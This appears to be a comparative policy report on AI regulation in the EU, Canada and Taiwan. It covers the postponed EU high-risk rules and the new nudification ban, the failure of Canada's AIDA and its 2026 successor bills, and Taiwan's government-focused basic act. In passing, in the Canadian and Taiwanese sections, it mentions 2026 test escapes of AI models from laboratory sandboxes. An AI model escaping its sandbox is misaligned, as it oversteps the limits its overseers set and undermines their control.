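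| Training staff to understand AI | Governments encourage it, and companies have no duty | Companies must take measures, but need not guarantee a result |
| Registering systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk after all | No longer required | Still required, with less information |
| "Nudification" apps | No rule | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Parliament and the Council trimmed several of the relaxations the Commission had proposed for companies, but they granted the longest delay available for the high-risk rules.

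### What the EU was waiting for

EU legislators give their reasons for a law in recitals, the numbered paragraphs at its front. In recital 40, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU attributed the postponement to delays in issuing standards and guidance, delays in setting up national authorities, and the extra costs these delays would cause. They did not mention any change in the technology.

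The late standards are the best documented of these reasons. A harmonised standard translates a legal duty into steps that an engineer can follow. The Commission orders it from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, has it listed in the Official Journal. A firm that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the law.

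The Commission ordered the standards in May 2023, before Parliament had adopted its position on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025. A timeline in the files of the Council of the EU shows that the Commission replaced the order in 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the duties were to begin. Even on-time delivery would have left firms no time to use the standards before then, and the timeline projected delivery in the third or fourth quarter of 2026.

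In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an "exceptional and temporary measure" to catch up. If a draft does well in its public consultation, they skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The cybersecurity draft reached public consultation only in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027. A firm that had to comply on 2 August 2026 would have had a three-week-old quality management standard and no cybersecurity standard.

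The missing guidance is also well documented, and the European Commission itself was responsible for producing it. Its proposal listed twelve sets of guidelines it had yet to finish, including how to tell whether a system is high-risk and how to meet the requirements if it is. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act changes aim to ease high-risk compliance pressure* adds that the Commission had missed a high-risk deadline of its own. Legislators seem to have worried that this would happen again, since they asked the Commission to have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays" and set dates for some of them. The guidance on monitoring a system after its sale is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start.

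Many national governments were late too, missing the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would apply the Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which gives no count. Without these authorities, nobody can approve the outside assessors who must certify some systems before sale. This is an obstacle for some makers of regulated products, but it is a poor reason to delay the rules on hiring, because vendors of hiring software can do the assessment themselves. Among the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors.

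The evidence on cost is the weakest. Commission staff conceded that they had "no reliable calculations" of what compliance costs, because most of the Act had not yet started. They still estimated that the delay would save companies €68–204 million a year, in three steps:

- An earlier study had put the yearly cost of the high-risk duties at €100–500 million, plus about €100 million for verification, or €200–600 million in total.
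- In September 2025 the staff surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow the Act early, and 44 replied. Asked how much more they would pay without standards, 20% said at least 80% more, 13.33% said 50–80% more, and 26.67% said 20–50% more. The others gave no figure.
- The staff took the average increase to be 34%, and 34% of €200–600 million is €68–204 million.

The average is 34% using the midpoint of each range, 80% for the top group, and no increase for firms that gave no figure. Leaving those firms out raises it to about 57%, so the estimate may be too low. The sample is also tiny. Shares of exactly 13.33% and 26.67% are possible only if 15 or 30 firms answered, and firms could choose which parts of the survey to fill in. The real saving could be several times larger or smaller.

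The Commission made no impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". It could have tested at least two options, a shorter delay and a delay only for the systems that need an outside assessor.

Staff mentioned the rapid evolution of AI agents only to explain why they could not predict how many systems the AI Office would have to supervise. Competitiveness is a more likely motive. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a set of slides for the member states, presents simplification as a way to support EU competitiveness and this package as the seventh of its kind. The standards were late, but a Commission with other priorities could have responded by writing its guidelines faster.

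### Could firms have complied on time?

A firm can comply with the law before the standards exist, although people who defend the delay often say otherwise. As Commission staff acknowledged, the standards are voluntary and a firm can show compliance in other ways. Without the standards, though, it has to guess what an authority will accept, and may have to redo the work when they appear. Makers of some regulated products were in a worse position, because they may assess themselves only if they apply either the standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise they need an outside assessor, and many countries were late in setting up the authorities that approve assessors.

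*AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, argued that postponing the August date would give legislators time to find out whether the Act works in practice. But legislators can't find out whether the high-risk duties work until those duties apply.

Companies asked for more time. In a public consultation, 77.5% of those developing AI said the timetable for the high-risk rules was their main difficulty. Among small firms answering a separate questionnaire, 30% cited uncertainty about whether the law covered them, and only 18% cited access to standards and similar tools. A delay does little for firms unsure whether they are covered unless the Commission uses it to publish clear guidelines.

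Consumer groups, some citizens and some standards bodies told the Commission that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Staff recorded this warning but did not estimate how much companies that had prepared early had already spent, although their survey covered those companies. The requirements changed little, so a risk assessment written for August 2026 should still be useful in December 2027. But the companies that prepared early have carried a cost for sixteen months that their competitors avoided, and they have less reason to believe the next date. The October 2025 shortcut on standards suggests that a near deadline also puts pressure on the people drafting them, and the amendment removed some of that pressure.

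Job applicants and others whom the rules protect also stood to benefit from the original date. Commission staff accepted that the delay could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but called this proportionate because applying the rules on time might have been unworkable or extremely expensive. Until December 2027, applicants can rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law, and on the AI Act's bans on a few practices, which have applied since February 2025. Anti-discrimination law can help someone whom an employer has treated unfairly, but it does not require the software vendor to test for bias beforehand or keep records that would help prove the unfair treatment.

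### Systems already on the market

Critics also object that some systems will never have to meet the duties, and Article 111 of the Act largely confirms this. The 2024 text already exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. The amendment moves this cutoff to the new start date, which gives vendors of hiring software sixteen more months to qualify for the exemption.

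The amendment also clarified that the exemption applies to a system's "type and model". A vendor that lawfully sold even one unit before the start date can keep selling that system, with no extra duties or certification, as long as its design stays the same. Legislators call this a grace period. Unlike South Korea's, it exempts private companies from the duties themselves and has no end date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

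Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications.

| What happens | Under the original dates | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| The first sale to a private employer is on 1 November 2027 | Duties apply from the first sale | No high-risk duties |
| The vendor sells the same version to another employer in 2029 | Duties apply | No high-risk duties |
| The vendor changes the design significantly in March 2028 | Duties already apply | Duties apply from the change |
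| The vendor designed the program for city councils and first sells it on 1 November 2027 | Duties apply from the first sale | Duties apply by 2 August 2030 |
| The first sale is on 3 December 2027 instead | Duties apply from the first sale | Duties apply from the first sale |

So two people who apply for similar jobs in 2029 may have different protection because one employer's program went on sale a month before the other's. The employer with the older program is also exempt from its share of the duties.

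Products may lose the exemption fairly quickly, since few software companies leave a product unchanged for years. How quickly depends on what counts as a significant change, which neither Article 111 nor the recital defines. Guidelines on a related term, "substantial modification", were among the twelve sets that the Commission still had to finish. Many newer hiring tools run on another company's language model, and it is unclear whether replacing that model changes the tool's design. Vendors have a reason to release products before December 2027 and then avoid redesigning them, even to fix a bias, though nobody can yet tell how many will do so.

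### A ban added along the way

The same amendment also banned AI nudification tools, a ban the Commission had not proposed. Earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of real people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led Parliament's work on the bill, pushed for a ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission confirmed in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

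The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law by selling a system made to produce such material. It also breaks the law if its ordinary image generator lacks reasonable safeguards and people can easily and repeatedly get such material out of it. A user breaks the law only by setting out to make the material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

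In this case legislators did point to changing technology, writing that "technological and societal developments" since 2024, including the widespread use of such systems, made the ban necessary. This is the only part of the amendment where the pace of AI clearly mattered, and legislators treated it as a reason to add a rule sooner.

The ban also took effect without the support that legislators had said the high-risk duties needed. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, but no harmonised standard specifies which ones do. A week before the start date, 81 members of Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Article 111 doesn't exempt older apps from the ban, so a nudification app released in 2024 is now illegal, while a hiring program released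 in late 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk duties.

The difference in treatment is defensible. Honest companies can obey most of the ban by not selling a product that few of them wanted to sell, so an early start costs them little even where nobody enforces it. The high-risk duties cost money from the first day, whether or not an authority checks. The harm from fake nude images is obvious, whereas bias in a hiring program often becomes visible only after someone tests for it. These are reasons to give narrow bans early dates and documentation-heavy duties later ones. They do not justify the same sixteen-month delay for every high-risk use, including those that need no outside assessor.

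The bill's deadline probably also helped the ban on nudification. Parliament and the Council had to finish the bill before 2 August 2026 for the postponement to work, and the ban was part of it. A separate bill on nudification would have had no such deadline, and the original AI Act had taken more than three years.

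## Canada's bill stalls and dies

In June 2022 the Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have been the country's first framework AI law. AIDA was the third part of a larger bill, C-27, whose other parts would have replaced the privacy law for businesses and created a tribunal for privacy cases. The AI legislation had no deadline like the one that hurried the EU's postponement. C-27 was still in committee two and a half years later, when it died as Prime Minister Justin Trudeau resigned and the parliamentary session ended.

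### A law for the government to fill in

AIDA would have covered businesses that develop, sell or run high-impact AI systems in trade between provinces or countries. They would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risks of harm and of "biased output", meaning output that treats people worse, without justification, because of race, sex or another ground that human rights law protects. The innovation minister would have enforced the law with help from a new AI and Data Commissioner in the same department. Some reckless or malicious uses of AI would have become crimes. The bill did not cover the government's own use of AI.

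The drafters did not say which systems were high-impact. In the House of Commons, Green MP Elizabeth May pointed out that a system would qualify if it met "the criteria for a high-impact system that are established in regulations", and that no such regulations existed, according to the debate transcript on openparliament.ca.

The omission was deliberate. The government's *Canada Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Companion document)*, published in March 2023, explained that regulations would let officials identify systems precisely, keep in step with foreign laws and update the criteria as the technology advanced. The government expected to spend six months consulting on the first regulations, twelve drafting them, three consulting on the drafts and three more bringing them into force. The law would therefore take effect at least two years after Parliament passed it, and no sooner than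 2025.

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, defended this design before the Commons industry committee on 26 September 2023. "We deliberately designed a flexible bill", he said, because AI was evolving so quickly (House of Commons, 2023). His model was the existing privacy law, which he said rested on broad principles and had stayed relevant for twenty years. But at the same hearing he called that law "completely outdated" when arguing for its replacement, which made it weak evidence for flexible drafting.

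Critics responded that the government was asking Parliament to approve a bill with little substance. The technology lawyer Barry Sookman described widespread unease that AIDA was "nothing but a shell of a bill". In *AIDA Companion Document*, Sookman (2023) also asked why members should pass a law on the strength of the companion document, an explanatory paper with no legal force. Both industry and civil society found the bill too vague, according to The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social-media algorithms into proposed AI law*.

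The critics had the stronger argument. Regulations are a good place for details that will go out of date, but the bill did not even specify which systems the law would apply to. Members who approved it at second reading in April 2023 could not have told an employer for certain whether its hiring software would be covered. The bill also had no review clause, so Parliament would have let the government decide most of the law's content without setting a date to review the results. When Sébastien Lemire, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether Parliament would automatically re-examine the law in, say, 2026, Champagne replied that a flexible framework did not need such a provision.

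### The amended text

Champagne described five groups of changes to AIDA at the September hearing and sent the wording on 28 November, seventeen months after the bill was introduced. He included an explanatory guide from the department, ISED (2023).

| Subject | Bill as tabled, June 2022 | Amendments, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Criteria left to regulations | Seven classes of use, which cabinet can change after weighing listed factors |
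| General-purpose systems | No separate rules | Duties before and after release |
| Who must comply | A broad category of "persons responsible" | Separate duties for developers of models, suppliers of systems and those who run them |
| Talking to a machine | No duty to disclose | People must learn promptly that they are dealing with AI if they could mistake it for a person |
| Enforcement | Powers held mainly by the minister | The commissioner investigates and audits, and the minister orders remedies |

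The seven classes were employment, access to services, biometric identification and assessment, the ranking and moderation of online content, health care and emergencies, courts, and policing. Most of this list did not depend on new technology. The companion document had already named screening for jobs and services, biometric systems, systems that influence behaviour at scale, and health and safety systems, which covered every class except courts and policing. The EU had proposed strict rules for hiring software in 2021. The Canadian government could have put a similar list in its first draft and still let cabinet revise it.

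The rules for general-purpose systems did respond to new technology, as ChatGPT had appeared five months after the bill. ISED defined these systems as ones designed for use, or for adaptation, in many fields and for many purposes, including purposes nobody had considered during development. Before releasing one, a company would have had to

- take measures concerning the training data,
- assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause,
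- set up measures to reduce that harm, and test them,
- build in features for human oversight,
- describe the system's abilities, limits and risks in plain language,
- make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated, and
- have a qualified outside party assess its compliance.

The outside assessment went further than the EU's rules, under which developers largely evaluate their own models. It also applied to general-purpose systems of every size, while the EU reserves its heaviest duties for the most advanced models. A start-up adapting a small model for many uses could have needed an outside assessment before its first sale.

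Even with the extra detail, cabinet would still have written much of the law. The section on first release had nine requirements, and eight of them referred to regulations that did not yet exist. Some had content of their own, such as the plain-language description, but the one on training data required only that companies take measures "in accordance with the regulations". After the November letter, Brad Vis, a Conservative member, was still complaining that officials did not know what they were doing and were therefore giving themselves enormous regulatory powers, according to the committee record on openparliament.ca.

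The amendments also limited the law to systems and models already on the market or in use, so developers would not have had to show compliance during research. This answered a common complaint that the original bill covered basic research. A list of lessons from AIDA on Mondaq raised that objection and argued that AI poses a reasonable risk only when somebody deploys it. The 2026 test escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with that argument. Under the amendments, Canada would have had much the same gap that the EU is now arguing about.

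### The voluntary code

The day after the September hearing, Champagne announced a code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023) calls the code "a critical bridge" to the day AIDA would take effect. Signatories promise to assess their systems' impact, test them for bias, make AI-generated content identifiable and act on incidents, among other things. The code overlaps heavily with the amendments, so firms that signed would have had a head start on complying with the law.

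More than thirty organisations had signed the code by November 2024, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), a briefing that prepares ministers for questions in the House. They included Mastercard, the telephone company TELUS and Cohere, of which only Cohere mainly develops large language models. ISED did not report whether any signatory had changed its practices, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the code made anyone safer.

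The same briefing still described the code as something firms could follow until AIDA became law. The bill died two months later, and since then the code has had no law to replace it.

### Thirty months

The bill's life divides into four stretches:

- From June 2022 to April 2023, ten months, it waited for the House to debate it and approve it in principle, at what is called second reading.
- From April to late September 2023, five months, it waited for the industry committee to begin its hearings.
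- From September to the end of November 2023, two months, the committee lacked the wording of the AI amendments.
- From then until January 2025, a little over thirteen months, the committee had the wording but never sent the bill back to the House.

Much of the delay in the first seventeen months arose because the government consulted people only after it introduced the bill. McCarthy Tétrault's *One Step Closer to AI Regulations in Canada* records the complaint that the government introduced AIDA without first consulting the public or industry. Champagne told the committee that the minister's office and department had since held more than 300 meetings about C-27. Jacques Généreux, a Conservative, thought these had been mostly about privacy. ISED reported that the most consistent request was for more clarity. If officials had heard this before tabling the bill, they might have introduced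 something close to the November text in 2022, though without the rules for general-purpose systems.

The government was also slow to bring the bill forward. Lemire complained that it had not been very active in raising C-27 in the House, and the ten months the bill took to reach second reading support the complaint.

AIDA then had to wait for the privacy reform. Members planned about thirteen meetings and gave the early ones to the privacy parts of the bill. In October they told Champagne that the AI amendments could wait until they returned to AI later. Unless the House split the bill, members who were content with AIDA could not pass it without also settling the privacy parts. Combining the two made some sense because AI systems often run on personal data. But the existing privacy law was more than twenty years old, and its replacement was also disputed, over the new tribunal and over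 when companies could use data without consent.

The dispute over the amendments was the most visible cause of the delay but probably added the least time. At the September hearing, Champagne described changes to the bill but had no text to hand over. Brian Masse, a New Democrat, asked how witnesses could comment on a law that the government had already decided to change. Geist (2023), a law professor, wrote that the minister "broke the hearings before they had really begun". Two days after the hearing, opposition members stopped the privacy commissioner's testimony and passed a motion demanding the amendments, according to Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023). Champagne sent an outline on 3 October, and members were still arguing later that month over whether he had complied. The committee was studying privacy in those weeks anyway,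 so the missing AI text can have delayed AIDA by two months at most.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What's Next After AIDA?* dates the bill's death to 6 January 2025, when Trudeau's resignation coincided with the prorogation of Parliament. Prorogation, which the governor general grants at the prime minister's request, closes a session without calling an election. Government bills that have not passed "die on the order paper", the list of pending business. The House can agree to revive bills in a new session, but an election followed, and bills do not survive an election. Trudeau's departure had nothing to do with AI, and if the bill had cleared the House a year earlier, it might well have become law by then.

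The speed of AI had little to do with the bill's failure. Champagne cited it repeatedly, but always as a reason to pass the bill quickly or keep it flexible. In his November letter he wrote, "It is pivotal that we pass AIDA now", and warned that expectations would be hard to change once AI permeated society. This is the entrenchment half of Collingridge's dilemma. ChatGPT did prompt some redrafting, to add rules for general-purpose systems, but the committee had those rules for more than a year. Vis wondered aloud whether Canada needed the AI part of the bill at all, which is different from arguing that it should pass later.

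The bill stalled, but the government never decided to wait for AI to settle or asked Parliament to wait. The government did learn something in the process, since the 2023 text was clearly better than the first, but that text never became law.

### The rules that remained

In the meantime, businesses in Canada still had to obey privacy, consumer protection and human rights law, and Health Canada regulated medical devices that use AI. As in the EU, human rights law did not require vendors to check a system for bias before selling it, but AIDA would have. AIDA's companion document concedes that people may never learn that a biased system has turned them down.

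Federal departments had been following a directive on automated decisions since 2019. Ontario introduced a bill on AI in its public sector in May 2024 and passed it that November. Both deal with the state's use of AI, which AIDA mostly did not cover, so they cannot replace duties on private companies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute also points to guidance from law societies and a draft guideline from the federal banking regulator on models used in decisions such as loan approvals.

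### Narrower bills in 2026

The new Parliament first met on 26 May 2025, with the Liberals still in government under Mark Carney. They could have reintroduced AIDA with the 2023 amendments. Instead, in June 2026, the government published a new AI strategy and introduced two narrower bills (Karadeglija, 2026, *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*). Canada lacked a framework statute by accident up to January 2025, but by June 2026 the government had chosen to go without one.

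Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, dates from 10 June. Its best-known provision would stop children under 16 from holding social media accounts, but the bill also covers chatbots. According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, a chatbot company would have to design its service to protect children, reduce the risk that the chatbot communicates harmful content or behaves harmfully, take emergency measures in a crisis, and publish a safety plan. The bill lists seven types of harmful content, including incitement to violence and material that induces a child to self-harm. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) adds that chatbots could not pose as humans.

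The government had by then lost some faith in voluntary measures. In its summary of C-34, it concedes that voluntary action by digital services "has not kept pace" with online harms, although the summary does not mention the 2023 code. But it has not given up on voluntary measures entirely. In its September 2026 framework for data centres, it only asks companies to follow responsible practices.

Bill C-36, tabled on 15 June, would replace the old privacy law. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the bill includes rights against automated decision-making and may not take effect until about 2030. Parliament Audit gives the maximum fine as $25 million or 5% of global revenue, while Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) gives $10 million or 3%. The two figures may apply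 to different kinds of offence.

A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce both bills. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI and digital innovation, promised "a regulator with teeth" in September (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”*). The online safety bill, C-34, would create the commission, and the privacy bill, C-36, would rely on it, so a delay to C-34 could hold up the enforcement of C-36 even though the government has separated the two.

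C-34 had reached the Commons heritage committee by early November. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reported that members planned at least sixteen hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. C-36 was waiting for the autumn session when Parliament returned in September. Even if C-34 passes, appointing the commission and producing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more, according to government estimates cited by Jacob Mantle, a Conservative.

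Some of the arguments about AIDA have come back. Geist counts dozens of questions in C-34 that the government has left to future regulations, and reports that one member defended this by saying that a bill answering them all would run to 1,500 pages. According to BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, regulations will largely determine which services the law covers. Critics of AIDA had objected to a commissioner working inside the department that promotes the AI industry. OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* similarly objects to moving privacy enforcement from an independent commissioner to a body that reports to Solomon.

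This time the government consulted before tabling its bill, C-34. It reconvened an expert group on online safety from March to May 2026 and drew on earlier public consultations and citizens' assemblies. It also picked a narrower subject, which makes the bill easier to understand even with gaps, because most people know what a chatbot is and few could have said what a high-impact system was. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) quotes Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, who welcomed the chatbot duties but said their effect would depend on the details.

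### What has no successor

| AIDA with the 2023 amendments | Nearest equivalent in the 2026 bills |
|---|---|
| Any AI system that people could mistake for a person must identify itself | Chatbots may not pose as humans |
| Developers make AI-generated output recognisable | Social media services label synthetic content |
| Duties on systems that rank or moderate online content | Duties on social media services concerning harmful content and children |
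| Companies check hiring and credit systems for bias before release | Individuals gain rights against automated decisions |
| Duties on AI used in health care, courts and policing | None specific to these uses |
| General-purpose systems undergo risk assessment, testing and outside assessment before release | Chatbot services reduce certain risks and publish safety plans |
| Operators stop a system after serious harm or a near miss and report it to the commissioner | Emergency measures when a chatbot user is in crisis |
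| A commissioner for AI across sectors | A commission for online safety and privacy |

The largest loss is AIDA's duties on high-impact systems, which were its original purpose. Under C-36, a rejected job applicant might be able to challenge an automated decision, but that does not replace a vendor's duty to look for bias beforehand. The rules for general-purpose systems survive only in part. C-34 would cover a company that offers a chatbot to the public, but a developer that sells a model to businesses for other uses would have no comparable duties. The government's summary of C-34 also mentions no equivalent of AIDA's proposed crimes.

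The stall has probably deprived Canadians of little protection so far, because even if Parliament had passed AIDA in December 2024, the government's two-year timetable would have brought it into force in December 2026 at the earliest. That loss will grow from now on, since the high-impact duties would by now be starting to apply and Canada has no bill to replace them.

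## Taiwan holds back its basic act for two years

Taiwan's government, unlike Canada's, announced that it was waiting. In July 2023 the vice premier promised a draft basic act on AI by September, but two weeks later the science minister held it back for fear of hindering innovation. The cabinet sent a bill to the legislature in August 2025, and the act took effect on 14 January 2026. It binds the government, not companies, and ministries have until January 2028 to write most of the rules companies would have to follow.

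### The draft promised for September 2023

Taiwanese legislators proposed an AI law well before ChatGPT was released. *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護* (章, 2026), a copyright scholar's article on the act, traces the first bill to May 2019, when Hsu Yu-jen and twenty colleagues introduced it. The Taiwan People's Party, a small opposition party, introduced another in September 2022, but neither passed. At a public hearing that December, legislators discussed AI alongside virtual currencies, financial technology and the metaverse, as part of a campaign to teach students about fraud and money laundering.

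By the summer of 2023 the government was writing its own bill. Vice Premier Cheng Wen-tsan told a start-up forum that it would be ready in September, when the legislature returned from recess. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the cabinet-level body drafting the bill, planned for it to define AI in law and cover privacy, data governance, risk controls, ethical principles and support for the industry, the Taipei Times reported.

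On 18 July Wu Tsung-tsong, the NSTC's minister, postponed the proposal. *NSTC to hold off on basic AI law proposal* (Chuang and Wu) attributed the delay to concern that a law might hinder innovation. That differs slightly from the argument that AI is changing too fast to legislate for, and learning more about the technology might not remove the concern. The minister did not abandon the bill, and said the same day that work on it was under way.

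The government then missed a second target, the end of 2023. A Taipei Times editorial the following May attributed this to the difficulty of promoting the technology and improving people's lives without unintended consequences. Taiwan also elected a new president in January 2024 and changed its cabinet in May, which probably slowed the work further. The new NSTC minister, Wu Cheng-wen, promised a draft by the end of October. The council published a text on 15 July 2024, consulted on it for 60 days, and met the deadline by sending the result to the cabinet on 22 October.

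*Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*, a press release from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA), dates the start of planning to 2024 and omits the draft that Cheng had promised and Wu had postponed.

### "Guidelines first, legislation second"

The government had an interim policy. In 2023 the cabinet set up a task force to coordinate digital law across ministries, and the task force adopted the principle of "guidelines first, legislation second". It also decided to write rules for particular fields before general ones, and to regulate the government before industry. MODA's *Deputy Minister Ning Yeh Shares AI Legal and Governance Strategies* records how the ministry presented this approach at a 2024 forum in Singapore.

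Guidelines are as easy to revise as secondary rules, and they let officials find out which requirements work before anyone writes them into a statute. Wu began on the day he held back the law, by presenting draft guidelines on how civil servants could use generative AI. As Pan (2023), in *NSTC releases draft AI rules for government staff*, described them, officials would have to

- write a risk assessment for tasks that use AI,
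- keep classified material and personal data out of AI tools,
- not use AI output directly for administrative purposes, and
- tell the public when they use AI in delivering policy.

The draft also covered contractors, state enterprises and public schools. The NSTC promised to watch new applications and adjust the rules, because the technology was moving quickly. The speed of AI is a better argument for rules that officials can revise than for doing nothing.

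But the guidelines left out much of what worried people. The Taiwan Association for Human Rights' *The Fundamental Law of Artificial Intelligence is a castle in the air* lists three disputed government projects: the Judicial Yuan's use of generative AI to draft criminal rulings, a Ministry of Justice tool that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, and a plan by the health insurance agency to build a diabetes risk model with Google. The Judicial Yuan is a separate branch of government, so rules for the cabinet and its agencies did not apply to it. The other two projects use AI for prediction, which rules for generative AI would largely not cover.

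Private companies had even fewer AI rules to follow. The financial regulator issued AI guidelines for its industry, and the laws on personal data, medical devices, financial services and copyright continued to apply. In June 2023 the intellectual property office wrote, in a letter 章 quotes, that training a model on large numbers of works involves copying them and requires the owners' permission. The letter shows that an agency can apply an old statute to AI by interpreting it, but interpretation alone could not create a new duty, such as testing hiring software for bias.

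The policy worked as intended for one document, MODA's handbook on AI in the public sector. MODA had agencies test the handbook for a year in 2025 and revised it in response to their comments, according to STUST's *Ministry of Digital Affairs Announces the Reference Handbook for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), a notice that the university forwarded to its staff. The final version came out by February 2026, a few weeks after the act, so the testing came too late to inform the legislation. It may still help the ministries now writing rules.

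### Ministries, parties and a call to suspend the bill

The final vote came 29 months after Wu's announcement. The NSTC took twelve months to publish a draft and three more for consultation and revision. The cabinet then kept the bill for ten months, and the legislature took four to pass it.

The cabinet spent part of its time deciding which ministry should be responsible. Ministers were already discussing this in July 2023. In February 2025, four months after the NSTC delivered its draft, the cabinet handed the bill to MODA. 章 explains that the bill touched on national security and high-risk uses, and that MODA was already in charge of risk management and data governance. The cabinet approved a text six months after the handover. The law firm K&L Gates, in *Taiwan's Executive Yuan Has Passed the Draft Bill of the Basic Act* (2025), called it "a slightly revised version" of the NSTC's draft.

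Meanwhile, legislators introduced bills of their own. Chuang, in *Taiwan's AI Basic Act set for 2025*, counted three or four in November 2024, all waiting for the cabinet's version. 章 cites at least eight from the current legislature. The parties do not seem to have disagreed much about ethics. Wang, in *Legislation of Ethical Norms for Artificial Intelligence*, compared the NSTC's draft with one from a private research foundation and found that the principles in both differed little from those of the main foreign jurisdictions. The legislature and the cabinet disagreed over who should be in charge. Six of the legislators' bills named a lead authority, but the cabinet's draft did not, and some bills called for a national committee under the premier. The cabinet answered that its existing meetings between ministries could handle any emergency.

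Committees had been holding hearings since April 2025, but by June the bill had stalled for lack of consensus. Chuang and Chan, in *Taiwan AI bill under question amid legislative and industry discord*, reported calls to suspend work on a comprehensive law until there was a clearer picture of the fast-growing AI market. Of the reasons given for delay in Taiwan, this one comes closest to waiting for AI to settle, and it came nearly two years after the delay began. The calls had little effect. The cabinet sent its bill to the legislature on 28 August, and the legislature passed the act on 23 December. The AI market had not become clear in those six months, but the government and the legislature had agreed on a text, mostly because the cabinet lost the argument about the committee.

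### Twenty articles addressed to the government

The act fills about four pages. Its definition of AI covers systems that can operate autonomously and that use machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions affecting a physical or virtual environment. The government must promote AI in line with seven principles: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness, and accountability.

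Most of the other articles give the government tasks. It must fund AI, subsidise the industry, open up public data, teach people about AI and help workers who lose their jobs to it. Agencies that use AI must assess the risks and adopt internal rules. The premier must chair a strategy committee that meets at least once a year. Companies have no general duty to test, document or report anything, and there are no fines. 章 therefore classes the act as soft law, like the approaches of Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and unlike the laws of the EU and South Korea, which carry penalties.

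The articles on risk come nearest to regulating companies, and they work in steps.

1. MODA draws up a risk classification framework that fits with international standards.
2. Each ministry uses the framework to write risk-based rules for its own field, and helps industry to write codes of conduct.
3. If a ministry, in consultation with MODA, finds that a product is a high-risk application, the product must carry a clear notice or warning.
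4. For high-risk applications, the government must settle who is liable and set up remedies, compensation or insurance.
5. Where AI harms people's lives, freedom or property, threatens national security, or discriminates or misleads in breach of existing law, the authorities must restrict or ban it under the relevant law.

The liability rules in step four exempt research done before a system is put to use, but not tests in a real environment. The act doesn't define a real environment, so it is unclear whether a model's escape from a laboratory sandbox would count as a test in one.

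Article 18 requires every agency to review the laws and measures it administers and, within two years (by 14 January 2028), fill the gaps and amend whatever conflicts with the act. Until then, where existing law has no answer, the responsible ministry consults the NSTC and interprets the law in keeping with the act. The act sets no deadline for its own review.

The general law came first, although the government's policy had been to write rules for individual fields before general ones. Most ministries are to write the rules for their fields under that law. The government did keep to its plan of regulating itself before industry.

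### What the wait changed

The NSTC's 2024 draft is the earliest full text from the government, so it is the best to compare with the act. TIPLO's *Taiwan NSTC rolls out draft proposal for Artificial intelligence Basic Act* (2024) summarises its 18 articles, and the human rights association's critique adds some detail.

| Subject | NSTC draft, July 2024 | Act, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority in charge | None named | The NSTC, with a strategy committee under the premier |
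| Risk classes | MODA sets up a framework | The same, and ministries must write rules that follow it |
| High-risk uses | Government sets conditions for liability, remedies, compensation or insurance | The same, with research exempt until tests in a real environment |
| Government's own use of AI | No procedure, according to the association | Risk assessment and internal rules |
| Clash with other laws | Interpretation should not hinder new technology | New technology and services take priority, within the seven principles |
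| Duties and fines for companies | None | None, apart from warnings on high-risk products |

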